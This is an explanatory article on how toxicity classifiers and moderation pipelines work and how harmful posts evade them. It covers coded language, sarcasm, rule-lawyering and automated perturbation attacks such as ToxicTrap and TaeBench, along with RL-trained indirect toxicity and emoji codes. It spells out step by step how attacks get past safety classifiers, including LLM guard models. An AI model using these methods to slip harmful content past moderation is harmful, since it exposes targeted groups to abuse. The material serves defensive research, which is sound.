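# Coded language, sarcasm and technical rule compliance in toxicity classification and content moderation

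## Toxicity classifiers and three ways a harmful post gets past them

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores or labels text for abusive or otherwise harmful content. Newspapers use such models to sort reader comments, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers to filter training data. They are one part of content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up, which come down and which reach fewer people. Spam filters and lists of banned words did some of this work for years before machine learning did. In July 2026, EFF, an American digital-rights group, traced how automated moderation grew after that. Facebook still called its use of AI against extremist content "fairly recent" in 2017. The pandemic then cut the human moderation workforce in 2020 just as social media use rose, and automation has since become the norm.

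People get harmful posts past toxicity classifiers by using words whose meaning outsiders miss, saying the opposite of what they mean, or keeping to the wording of a rule while doing what it was meant to prevent. Researchers usually stress-test classifiers differently, with perturbation attacks, in which an algorithm changes characters or words in a text that the classifier already catches until the classifier no longer flags it. Research on the other three methods is limited. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarised a review of 56 studies of automated hate speech detection, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate speech, which conveys hate by implication, without slurs or open attacks.

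### From a post to a decision

Talk, a comment system for news sites, is a small working example of a moderation pipeline. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* explains that Talk gets a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for each comment from Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The site sets a threshold, 0.8 by default, and comments that score below it appear normally. If a comment scores above it, Talk warns the commenter, who may rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it in a queue for a human moderator, who sees the score and decides whether to publish the comment.

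Other sites combine scores, thresholds and human review differently. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes some sites where a person decides with the score as a guide, and others where a person sees only the posts close to the threshold. It also describes sites with little money that automatically delete posts scoring above the threshold, which Jigsaw advises against. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta also lets software decide what happens to posts that users report, wherever the software can analyse the content, so a report does not guarantee human review.

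Meta also trains its models on reviewers' decisions about which policy a post violates, as its *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. A reviewer who fails to recognise a coded insult may therefore let the post through and also introduce a mistake into the next model's training data.

Two kinds of error follow from any threshold. A false negative is a harmful text that the system passes, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, of which 80 are harmful. With invented but plausible numbers, one and the same classifier might perform like this:

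| Threshold | Harmful comments caught | Harmful comments missed (false negatives) | Harmless comments flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 10 | 160 |

Every row uses the same model. At a threshold of 0.9, the site rarely flags harmless comments but misses most of the abuse. At 0.4, it misses little, but 160 of the 230 comments it flags are harmless. The right setting depends on what a flag does. If flagged comments go into a queue, the 160 false positives waste a moderator's afternoon, but if the site deletes flagged comments, it silences people who did nothing wrong.

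Harmful posts are usually rare, which makes the trade-off between missing them and wrongly flagging harmless posts worse than the percentages suggest. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a classifier to find personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, where about one comment in a hundred is an attack. At a threshold of 0.425, where false positives and false negatives are equal in number, the classifier caught 63% of the attacks, and 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. It wrongly flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but there were so many harmless comments that these mistakes were as numerous as the 37% of attacks it missed.

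Companies change these settings, sometimes as much for political reasons as for technical ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* reports that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, and that the company would rely on user reports for lesser violations. This change moved Meta up a row in the table. A system can also remove many harmless posts and miss many harmful ones at the same time. Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, while in many instances the company's systems failed to detect hate speech.

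Lowering the threshold also has limits, since a site can catch a harmful comment that scores 0.05 only by flagging nearly everything. Much of the difficulty with coded and ironic posts comes from such low scores.

### Perspective and the Jigsaw comment data

Researchers learned most of what they know about toxicity classifiers from Perspective. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, and offered it for free. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Some test Perspective, while others use its scores to measure incivility online, filter language models' training text, or evaluate the models' output. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity and several other attributes, but most research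 uses only the toxicity score.

Jigsaw also supplied much of the data. One public collection, the Wikipedia comments from *Ex Machina*, has 115,737 comments, each labeled by at least ten paid crowd workers. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes the larger collection, Civil Comments, as reader comments from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published toxicity labels for 1.8 million of these comments, 8% of them toxic.

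Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Old results will then be hard to check. They were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so a published figure applies only to Perspective as it was on a certain date. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

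### What a classifier learns from labels

Developers build a toxicity classifier by collecting comments, paying people to label them, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels, without writing in a definition of toxicity. The best classifier in the Wikipedia project used sequences of one to five characters. Through training, sequences that appear often in attacks and rarely elsewhere come to raise the score, and swear words contain many of them. Later versions of Perspective were far more complex. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network of the kind behind modern language models, trained on 38 million labelled records. Such a network can take account of word order and context, but it is still trained to match the labels.

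Borkan and colleagues write that models "often learn the simplest associations that can predict the labels". The association between offensive words and toxicity is about the simplest. Words for groups that people often attack are nearly as simple a cue. In the Civil Comments data, 8% of all comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention gay people are. A model can reduce its training error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and early versions of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw itself published this failure and added harmless comments containing such words to the training data, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

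A model that relies on offensive words will also miss harmful comments that don't contain them. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and four other commercial services on sets of comments that were half hateful and half not. Perspective missed 20.9% of the harmful comments in Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and 75.4% of those in ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate.

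The comparison slightly favors the explicit side, since Civil Comments was labeled under Jigsaw's own guidelines and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. On a collection of real posts with implicit hate, the miss rate was 55%, still more than double the rate on Civil Comments. Some of the misses were due to the threshold. AUC measures a classifier without a threshold, as the probability that it scores a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the harmful comments it missed.

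That remedy works poorly on subtler material. Lees and colleagues gave their new model extra training on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, but its AUC there was still only 0.607, compared with 0.977 on ordinary English comments. At 0.607, the scores of harmful and harmless comments overlap so much that no threshold separates them well.

### Whose verdict counts as correct

All these error rates depend on someone knowing the right answer. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive others out of the conversation, so toxicity depends on how readers react, and readers differ. "You absolute muppet" is affectionate between friends but insulting from a stranger. A football forum might allow both uses, while a children's site might allow neither. Perspective looks only at the words, so it gives the comment the same score in all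 these cases.

Competent people disagree even about identical text. Most comments in the Wikipedia data did not get a unanimous rating. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, in line with similar projects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wulczyn and colleagues conceded that one can argue "there is no single true class". When they trained the classifier on the share of raters who saw an attack instead of on the majority vote, it became better even at predicting the majority vote, so the split among raters evidently carries information.

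According to Hartmann and colleagues, toxicity scores correspond neither to agreement among raters nor to severity. They dispute the reading, found in an explanation quoted by a GitHub user, that a score of 0.8 means 8 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. They also say that researchers who count everything above 0.7 as toxic are often using a convention that nobody has checked for their data.

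Whether a post counts as a false negative also depends on the policy. Toxicity covers rudeness to anyone, while hate speech rules protect people on grounds such as religion or race, so a comment can be toxic without breaking a hate speech rule. Even Jigsaw had two versions of its standard. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but under its instructions to raters, either was enough. In the cases below, people often disagree about the standard itself.

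### Coded language, sarcasm and technical compliance

Coded language consists of words, phrases or emojis whose intended meaning differs from the plain one and is known to a group of readers. Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that social media users write "corn" for porn. Someone who advertises "corn" on a site that bans pornography is relying on that second meaning being missing from the classifier's labelled examples. It stays missing until enough people have used it and the raters have learned it. The platform can then retrain its model, but by that time users may have moved to another word.

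Sarcasm uses words everyone understands, but the writer means something different from their literal meaning. For example, a colleague accidentally deletes the team's files, and someone posts, "Another triumph from our resident expert." The wording is complimentary, but a reader who knows about the files can recognize the insult. A classifier that receives only the sentence lacks the context to do so, as would a person who saw nothing else.

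Technical compliance means meeting the literal terms of a rule while doing what the rule was written to prevent. Suppose a forum forbids members to call each other liars, and one of them writes: "The rules don't let me call Sam a liar, so I won't." Everyone still recognizes the insult. Better comprehension might be enough to handle coded language and sarcasm, but here a moderator who understands the post perfectly still has to decide whether to enforce the rule's wording or its purpose.

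A single post can combine these methods. If a site's rule is a list of banned words, for instance, any coded substitute also complies with the letter of the rule. The distinction still matters because new vocabulary requires new training data, sarcasm requires context, and technical compliance requires a better rule or permission to look past the existing one. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its newer systems understand fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. However, the results it gives there concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and include no error rate for coded language.

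Harmless users rely on the same devices. Tanaya Narendra, an Indian doctor and sex educator, spells sex as "seggs" in her subtitles. Meta had flagged a handful of her videos for sexual content and told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who did not follow it, so she changed her vocabulary instead of appealing. Researchers use the term algospeak for coded language that people adopt to avoid automated moderation, whether the filter is real or only supposed. Creators have no official list of forbidden words, so they guess and copy each other's guesses. Because the word alone does not distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones, a platform that treats "seggs" as a sexual term will flag Narendra again along with anyone who uses it to sell what the rules forbid.

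## How automated perturbation attacks work and why they do not produce coded language

A perturbation attack is meant to produce text that a classifier passes but people still recognize as abusive. A program can turn a file of old comments into hundreds of thousands of test cases without a human writer. But the program's design mostly keeps it from producing words like "corn" and "seggs."

### The four components of an attack

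*TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a software library for such attacks, splits an attack into four components. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation produces altered versions of a text, for example by swapping words. The constraints reject versions that stray too far from the original. The search method selects which word to change next and which version to keep. A recipe is one combination of the four.

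For toxicity classifiers the goal function is simple. If F is the classifier, x the seed text and x′ the altered text, the attack succeeds when

F(x) ≠ benign and F(x′) = benign.

This condition covers only the classifier's outputs. Whether x′ is still abusive depends on the transformation and the constraints. Together they define S(x), the set of all texts that the transformation can produce from x and that satisfy the constraints. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set the attack search space. Even the best search method can only return a member of S(x).

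Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, give a mild example. The seed is "Because Sword is an imbecile!", and the altered text, which the classifier passed, is "Because Sword is an knucklehead!" The example comes from ToxicTrap, a family of recipes that Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, designed for toxicity classifiers. The recipe they recommend would treat the sentence like this:

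1. The program replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records how far the classifier's "benign" score rises. "Imbecile" carries nearly all the abuse, so it should rank first.
2. The program collects replacements for "imbecile". It takes the 20 nearest words in GloVe, a table that places words with similar uses close together, and adds respellings with inserted, deleted or swapped letters or with look-alike characters.
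3. It discards replacements that are a different part of speech. It also discards any that make the new sentence too unlike the old one. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, supplies the similarity score, and the minimum is 0.84.
4. It sends the surviving versions to the classifier and keeps the one with the highest benign score. If the classifier passes that version, the attack is over. Otherwise the program goes on to the next word.

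The recipe nominally caps the share of words changed at 10%. Changing one word in five exceeds that, so the cap evidently does not apply strictly to short texts. Bespalov and colleagues tried the recipe on a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data. It succeeded with 99% of the toxic comments the classifier had caught, after about 48 queries per comment.

### From "idiiot" to "love"

The first attacks on Perspective were done by hand. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed altered sentences into its public demonstration page on February 24, 2017. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%, and adding a dot inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. A respelling that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. Adding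 "not" had less effect. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still scored 84%, compared with 91% for the original insult, which suggests that the score depended much more on the offensive words than on what the sentence said.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, automated the idea and tested it on seven hate speech classifiers. Their programs swapped letters in the middle of words, replaced letters with digits, added or removed spaces, and appended harmless words. The most damaging combination was to delete every space and add the word "love". This reduced F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, to 0.01 or less on the five classifiers that worked with whole words. Those classifiers treat a sentence without spaces as one unknown word. On the two that worked with characters, F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The same changes lowered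 Perspective's scores for nine insulting sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37.

By then Jigsaw had updated Perspective, and most of the 2017 respellings had lost much of their effect. The "idiiot" sentence scored 0.94 when Gröndahl and colleagues retested it, and 0.88 in a 2022 test reported in *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023). *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) claims that Perspective has not significantly improved since 2017. That may well be true of negated insults, which are the paper's subject, but the repeated tests contradict it for respelled ones.

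### What 25 recipes produced

Attacks like these take hours to run and often spoil the text, so Zhu and colleagues ran many of them once, cleaned up the output and published it as TaeBench for others to test their own classifiers. They used 25 recipes: 20 variants of ToxicTrap and five older attacks (DeepWordBug, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler) that target text classifiers in general. The recipes altered toxic texts from Jigsaw's comment data and a collection of offensive tweets to attack three classifiers that the team had trained for the purpose. This produced 936,742 altered texts. Automatic filters then reduced this number, and human annotators rated a random sample of 200 texts from each stage.

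| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to annotators | Natural, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After the naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After the toxicity filter (TaeBench) | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

With samples of 200, differences of a point or two mean nothing, but the first row does show that more than one raw text in ten was no longer toxic. In one failed example, the program took "Facebook is a platform for sophomoric idiots to publicly post examples of their stupidity" and changed "idiots" to "organisations" and "stupidity" to "achievements". In another, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" became a sentence about "capable geeks". The classifier was right to pass both, but the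 goal function counts them as successful attacks.

Part of the problem is how programs choose replacement words. Some recipes use BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and "capable" fits the blank as well as "incompetent" does. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that human raters generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning of the old one, whichever attack had chosen it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that 38% of the changes made by two synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgment, the attack success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points. Insults seem to survive substitution better. "Knucklehead" does not mean quite the same thing as "imbecile", but it is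 still an insult, and TaeBench requires only that the text be toxic.

Zhu and colleagues then ran the filtered texts through four moderation systems that the recipes had never queried: Detoxify, an open-source classifier; Llama Guard, a language model that screens chatbot conversations; NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-3.5-turbo in this test; and OpenAI's moderation service. All four versions date from 2024 or earlier. The last column of the table comes from a companion set of harmless comments, which the same recipes had altered until a classifier flagged them.

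| System | Original toxic comments missed | Altered toxic comments missed | Original toxic tweets missed | Altered toxic tweets missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% | 60.3% |

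Attack success rates cover only altered toxic texts, so they are easy to misread without the error rates for harmless and original comments. NeMo Guardrails had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless comments. Llama Guard's rate was 77%, but it missed 44% of the toxic comments even before they were altered. OpenAI's system missed slightly more of the original comments than of the altered ones, so the attack was ineffective on that material. A selection effect probably explains this. TaeBench included an altered text only if a classifier had flagged the seed text and the toxicity filter had then recognized the altered version as toxic, and both conditions favor obvious abuse.

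### Training on altered texts

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts, labeled as toxic, to the training data. Zhu and colleagues tried it on DistilBERT, a small language model. The share of altered TaeBench comments it missed fell from 75.0% to 14.6%, while its F1 on ordinary comments fell by only one point. For a version of Detoxify, the miss rate fell from 54.3% to 23.3%. The quality filters contributed little to this gain, since an equal number of unfiltered texts lowered the miss rates to 16.6% for DistilBERT and 22.9% for Detoxify.

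The training raised the share of altered harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic from 56% to 75% for DistilBERT and from 2% to 23% for Detoxify. The training data included only about 1,500 altered harmless comments, but repeating them until they matched the number of altered toxic ones lowered the rates to 53% and 4%.

Adversarial training also helps to some extent against attacks that were not in the training data. Bespalov and colleagues trained a tweet classifier on the output of five other recipes and then attacked it with ToxicTrap, whose success rate fell from 72% to 6%. They suggest that the unseen attack resembled the ones in the training data, which is plausible because nearly all such recipes respell words or swap in synonyms. The results of Gröndahl and colleagues fit this explanation. Training repaired nearly all the damage from replacing letters with digits, which follows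 a fixed rule, but it did almost nothing to protect word-based classifiers against the removal of spaces, which turns every sentence into a new "word". Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted in 2017 that anyone could train a model on all variants of every word. TaeBench trains a classifier on respellings and synonyms, so there is no reason to expect that training to help with a word that is neither.

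### Why coded words lie outside the search

An attack can produce a coded text only if that text belongs to S(x) for some seed x that the classifier flags. The argument that this hardly ever happens has several steps, only some of which are based on measurements.

By definition, F(x) must not be benign, so the attack cannot use a seed post that the classifier already scores low. Bespalov and colleagues state that they attacked only texts the classifier had caught. In the test by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, so an attack on Perspective could have started from only the remaining quarter. Requiring a flagged seed does not by itself rule out coded language, because a program might in principle start with an explicit post and replace the explicit word with a coded one.

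Whether an automated attack would produce coded language depends on where its replacement words come from. The word-swapping recipes in TaeBench take them from WordNet (an electronic thesaurus), from GloVe or a similar table, or from words that BERT proposes. Coded words are probably missing from these sources or present only in their ordinary sense. A table compiled before a word was coined has no entry for it. An old word with a new use, such as "corn" for "porn", does have an entry, but it is probably close to "wheat" and far from "porn". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) points out that attacks based on WordNet ignore differences even between the word senses it records. Looking up a list of documented codes in these sources would test this inference, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bespalov and colleagues did so.

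A recipe that replaces letters could produce the code word "corn" by accident, because it differs from "porn" by one letter. But the recipe could just as easily produce "born" or "torn", and none of its four components could distinguish the word that some readers understand as code from the words that nobody does.

The constraints are the next obstacle to coded language. Of the 25 recipes in TaeBench, 23 use a sentence encoder to compare the altered text with the seed. If the encoder's training data contained "corn" only as a cereal, a sentence about selling corn will get a low similarity score against a seed about selling porn, and the program will discard it. This too is inference, and it does not apply to the other two recipes, because one has no special constraints and the other only counts changed characters. Researchers have measured the opposite error, in which altered text passes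 the check despite losing the seed's meaning. The "capable geeks" sentence came from a ToxicTrap recipe, so it passed a similarity check although the insult had gone. A higher threshold would have stopped that sentence, but it would also make it harder for a coded word to get through.

Automated attacks also typically assume that the altered text keeps the true label of the original. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) builds this assumption into its notation. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) observes that spelling attacks generally assume the meaning is preserved, without checking. For synonyms the assumption usually holds, as the 88.5% in TaeBench shows. It has no basis for a coded word, because the label depends on whether some group of readers uses the word in that way. Nothing in the seed text can establish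 that, so someone who knows the group has to confirm it.

Finally, quality control may remove any coded texts that remain. The toxicity filter in TaeBench kept a text only if two models classified it as toxic. One was Mistral, a small general-purpose language model with 76% accuracy on this task, and the other was a classifier that the team had trained on its own annotations. The filter discarded 137,110 texts. Based on samples labelled by human annotators, 88.0% of the texts were toxic before this step and 94.2% after it, which would mean that about three quarters of the discarded texts were toxic. The samples are small, so the true share could be about 60% to 90%, but even at the low end, most of the discarded texts were usable.

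The calculation shows that a model-based filter can discard a large amount of harmful text without any sign of it in the headline figures. It is reasonable to guess that coded texts would be among the first it discards, since it can keep only what both models recognize. But the calculation does not show that the discarded texts were coded. Some may have been discarded because the prompt asked Mistral about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, whereas the annotators also had to count sexual content as toxic.

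The main weakness of this argument is that researchers can change the attack's components. They could add a table of known codes to the transformation and drop the similarity check. The attack would then produce thousands of coded texts, but only with codes that someone had already found and written down.

### Respellings collected from people

Le and colleagues extracted over 600,000 respellings from more than 18 million sentences that people had written online. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for its sound and groups words that share a code, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty". To attack a classifier, it looks up the most important word in a sentence and tries replacing it with spellings that people have used.

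Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the spellings that older attacks produce. They generated respellings of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. The comments contained only 7.1% of TextBugger's respellings and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. On Reddit, a test of five very common swear words that counted only spellings used by at least 50 people found 51.6% for TextBugger, zero for DeepWordBug and 82.4% for ANTHRO. TextBugger and DeepWordBug, two of the recipes behind TaeBench, therefore produce many spellings that hardly anyone uses. People repeat letters, insert hyphens, and write "democRATs", where the capitals spell an insult.

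These respellings do get past classifiers. Perspective's precision on toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when ANTHRO randomly respelled up to half of each sentence, and to 0.12 under a targeted attack that combined ANTHRO with TextBugger. Adversarial training on respellings from a separate collection of comments also helped here, reducing ANTHRO's success rate against BERT on three datasets from 71–82% to 30–41%.

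NoisyHate is a fixed test set built from the same resource. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from Jigsaw's data, used a BERT model to find the most important word in each, and replaced it with a human respelling from ANTHRO. Paid workers compared each of the 2,120 resulting sentences with its original, and 1,339 remained after the team removed careless answers and poor respellings. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the respelled ones, and BERT caught 55.7% of the respelled ones. Workers accepted 89% of spellings such as "repubLIEcans", where the capitals form a second word, more than for any other type.

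That last type comes closest to coded language because the spelling adds something the plain word lacks. But every reader can see what was added, while coded language depends on most readers missing it.

ANTHRO also ties every variant to a known word, on a principle Le and colleagues call "similar sound, similar meaning, different spelling". This rules out both of the earlier examples. "Corn" starts with a different letter from "porn", so it gets a different sound code. "Seggs" sounds like "sex" but is three edits away, and Le and colleagues allowed only one edit in their attacks. NoisyHate is even more restrictive, because Ye and colleagues first removed all sentences with non-standard English words. That step would have removed any comment with a newly coined code word.

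### Texts generated by language models

Language models can write a hostile sentence from scratch, without a flagged seed or a table of synonyms. Some recent studies use this ability only to produce new seeds. *HateBench* (2025) and a re-run of it, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), have language models write hate speech and then use existing attack libraries to alter its characters, words and sentences, so the search covers the same kinds of edits as earlier attacks.

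In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese language model, Qwen3-8B, to express toxicity indirectly. They first trained it to answer a discussion prompt with a toxic reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when GPT-4o-mini labeled a reply safe, and also when a language model acting as judge found the reply natural and indirect but still harmful in intent. One example shows the intended style: "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." Four smaller models then respelled the replies with characters that sound alike, swapped characters, traditional script or emojis.

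The team tested seven detectors and counted only replies that an independent judge had found toxic. On average, the detectors missed 59.5% of the replies after the first stage, 68.4% after the training for indirectness and 69.5% after the respelling. After the respelling, two commercial moderation services, from Tencent and Baidu, missed more than 91%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 68%, and DeepSeek-R1 42%. Human raters confirmed that the training for indirectness had made the replies more indirect, from 3.5 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, without making them harmless. Replies modeled on sarcastic posts were especially hard to detect. GPT-5.4 missed 85% of them, compared with 53% of those modeled on direct attacks.

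Indirect wording added nearly nine points and respelling only one. The order of the stages exaggerates the contrast, because respelling came last, when the detectors already missed most of the texts. Even so, this is good evidence that generation narrows the gap for implied meaning. The generated texts are also useful for defense. A detector that Kang and colleagues trained on them reached 92.0% accuracy on five public test sets, compared with 90.8% for training on a mixture of the public data.

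The training procedure is less likely to produce coded language, because it favors hints that a language model can decode. If the judge could not decode a text, it would detect no harmful intent and give a low reward, and the independent toxicity check might then discard the text. The last step of the argument about TaeBench therefore also applies here, and it is again an inference. Any reader of Chinese can understand the keyboard joke without inside knowledge.

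One could also ask a model to invent the codes. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3 produce 58,197 slang usages and compared them with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary has a fairly even balance of new coinages and old words with new meanings, while both models strongly preferred coinages to reused words like "corn". The models' slang was also about topics such as energy and excitement, while human slang is more often about sex and profanity. Wu and Sun suspect that safety training explains the choice of topics. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at inventing codes.

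Two simulation studies come closest to the way codes arise. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024) and its successor, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025), language-model agents try to pass information to one another and adapt their wording as a supervising agent restricts what they write. The recipient has to understand the coded expression, which no perturbation attack requires. But the recipient is another agent, and a toxicity classifier needs to recognize the codes that people use. The simulated expressions become such codes only if people adopt them.

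## How coded words and emojis carry a meaning outsiders miss

A coded word works only if some readers can work out what the writer meant from what is on the screen. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classified coded expressions by how readers recover that meaning, leaving aside the topic and the writer's reasons. They combined earlier lists of codes with linguistic theory, tried the resulting classification on posts, and revised it until a fresh sample of 300 posts called for no new class, which left 11 classes. Two annotators then found 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, collected between October 2025 and May 2026.

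The table groups the classes by what a reader needs to decode the expression. The grouping is rough. For example, "DV" for domestic violence is visibly an abbreviation, but a reader also needs some knowledge to expand it.

| What the reader needs | Class | What the writer does | Expressions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible form, or its sound | Orthographic transformation | Changes, masks or separates letters | 228 |
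| | Phonetic substitution | Writes something that sounds like the intended word | 365 |
| | Formal compression | Shortens the expression to initials or a fragment | 382 |
| | Morpho-lexical encoding | Blends words or adds prefixes and suffixes | 68 |
| A decoding rule | Formal encoding systems | Applies a cipher or another reversible rule | 138 |
| | Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches to another language or script | 13 |
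| Shared social knowledge | Conventional sign reassignment | Gives an existing word, number or symbol a new agreed meaning | 194 |
| | Referential alias encoding | Uses a nickname for a particular person or company | 32 |
| | Semantic circumlocution | Describes or hints at the thing without naming it | 176 |
| | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Names something similar or closely associated | 50 |
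| | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Uses emojis or other symbols | 91 |

"Not see" for "Nazi" belongs to the first group. Anyone who reads it aloud hears the intended word, even if the code is new to them. About 60% of the expressions are in this group. Perturbation attacks that change characters mainly imitate orthographic transformation, which accounts for only 13%. These shares describe the sample, not the two platforms, because the team deliberately included many posts with known codes.

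Pig Latin turns "sex" into "ex-say" by a rule. A reader who knows the rule can decode any word written with it, even one nobody has encoded before. A program can too, if its developer thought of the rule.

A reader has to learn from other people that "accountant" can mean "sex worker", or work it out from several posts, because neither the spelling nor a rule reveals it. The word also keeps its ordinary meaning, so most posts that use it are about actual accountants. This group, which makes up 31% of the expressions, comes closest to coded language in the strict sense, but it also includes expressions that hide nothing. For example, Firoozfar and colleagues count "passed away" for "died" as a circumlocution, although adult English speakers understand it.

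Of the 1,737 expressions, 257 combine several mechanisms. In "161", for example, each digit stands for a letter's position in the alphabet, so the number spells AFA, and readers must also know that AFA stands for Anti-Fascist Action. A program could apply the alphabet rule to every number it finds, but it would also decode a bus route numbered 161 as AFA. Firoozfar and colleagues found that describing the 11 classes in a prompt helped language models spot coded posts, but they warn against removing posts on that basis, because identifying the mechanism is not enough to determine whether a message is harmful.

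### Emojis that depend on sound, language and the thread

Decoding an emoji can take two steps. *CyberWell Policy Recommendations* (Cohen Montemayor, 2025) describes the juice box emoji as an antisemitic code. The reader has to name the picture, "juice", and then hear "Jews". Another example, "tiny hat", refers to the yarmulke and doesn't depend on sound. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, sent these comments to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, for cases that included monkey emojis aimed at Black people.

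An emoji can have different meanings in different languages. According to Cohen Montemayor, the monkey emoji often appears in antisemitic posts in Arabic, where it alludes to interpretations of a verse in the Quran, but rarely in English ones. Some coded comments contain no words. When the Jewish influencer Lizzy Savetsky posted a family photo for the Jewish New Year, two users replied with a rat and a devil emoji. To recognize these insults, a classifier would need the post as well as the comment, and perhaps also Savetsky's profile, where she describes herself as Jewish.

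CyberWell campaigns for stricter enforcement and chose its examples to support that case. The examples show that people use the codes, but without counts of harmless uses, they don't show how often "juice box" refers to an actual drink.

### The two audiences of a dog whistle

Some coded language has to work on two audiences at once. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018) uses the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition of a dogwhistle, in which the speaker deliberately allows two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message for part of the audience, and conceals that message from the rest. This is useful to politicians because, as *An account of overt intentional dogwhistling* (2022) points out, they address voters with conflicting values and want to win over one group without alienating the others.

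*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) uses the example of US senator Josh Hawley, who criticized a "cosmopolitan agenda". Most listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or international, but those who know its antisemitic history can hear "Jewish". According to the paper, these insiders also learn that the speaker seems to be one of them.

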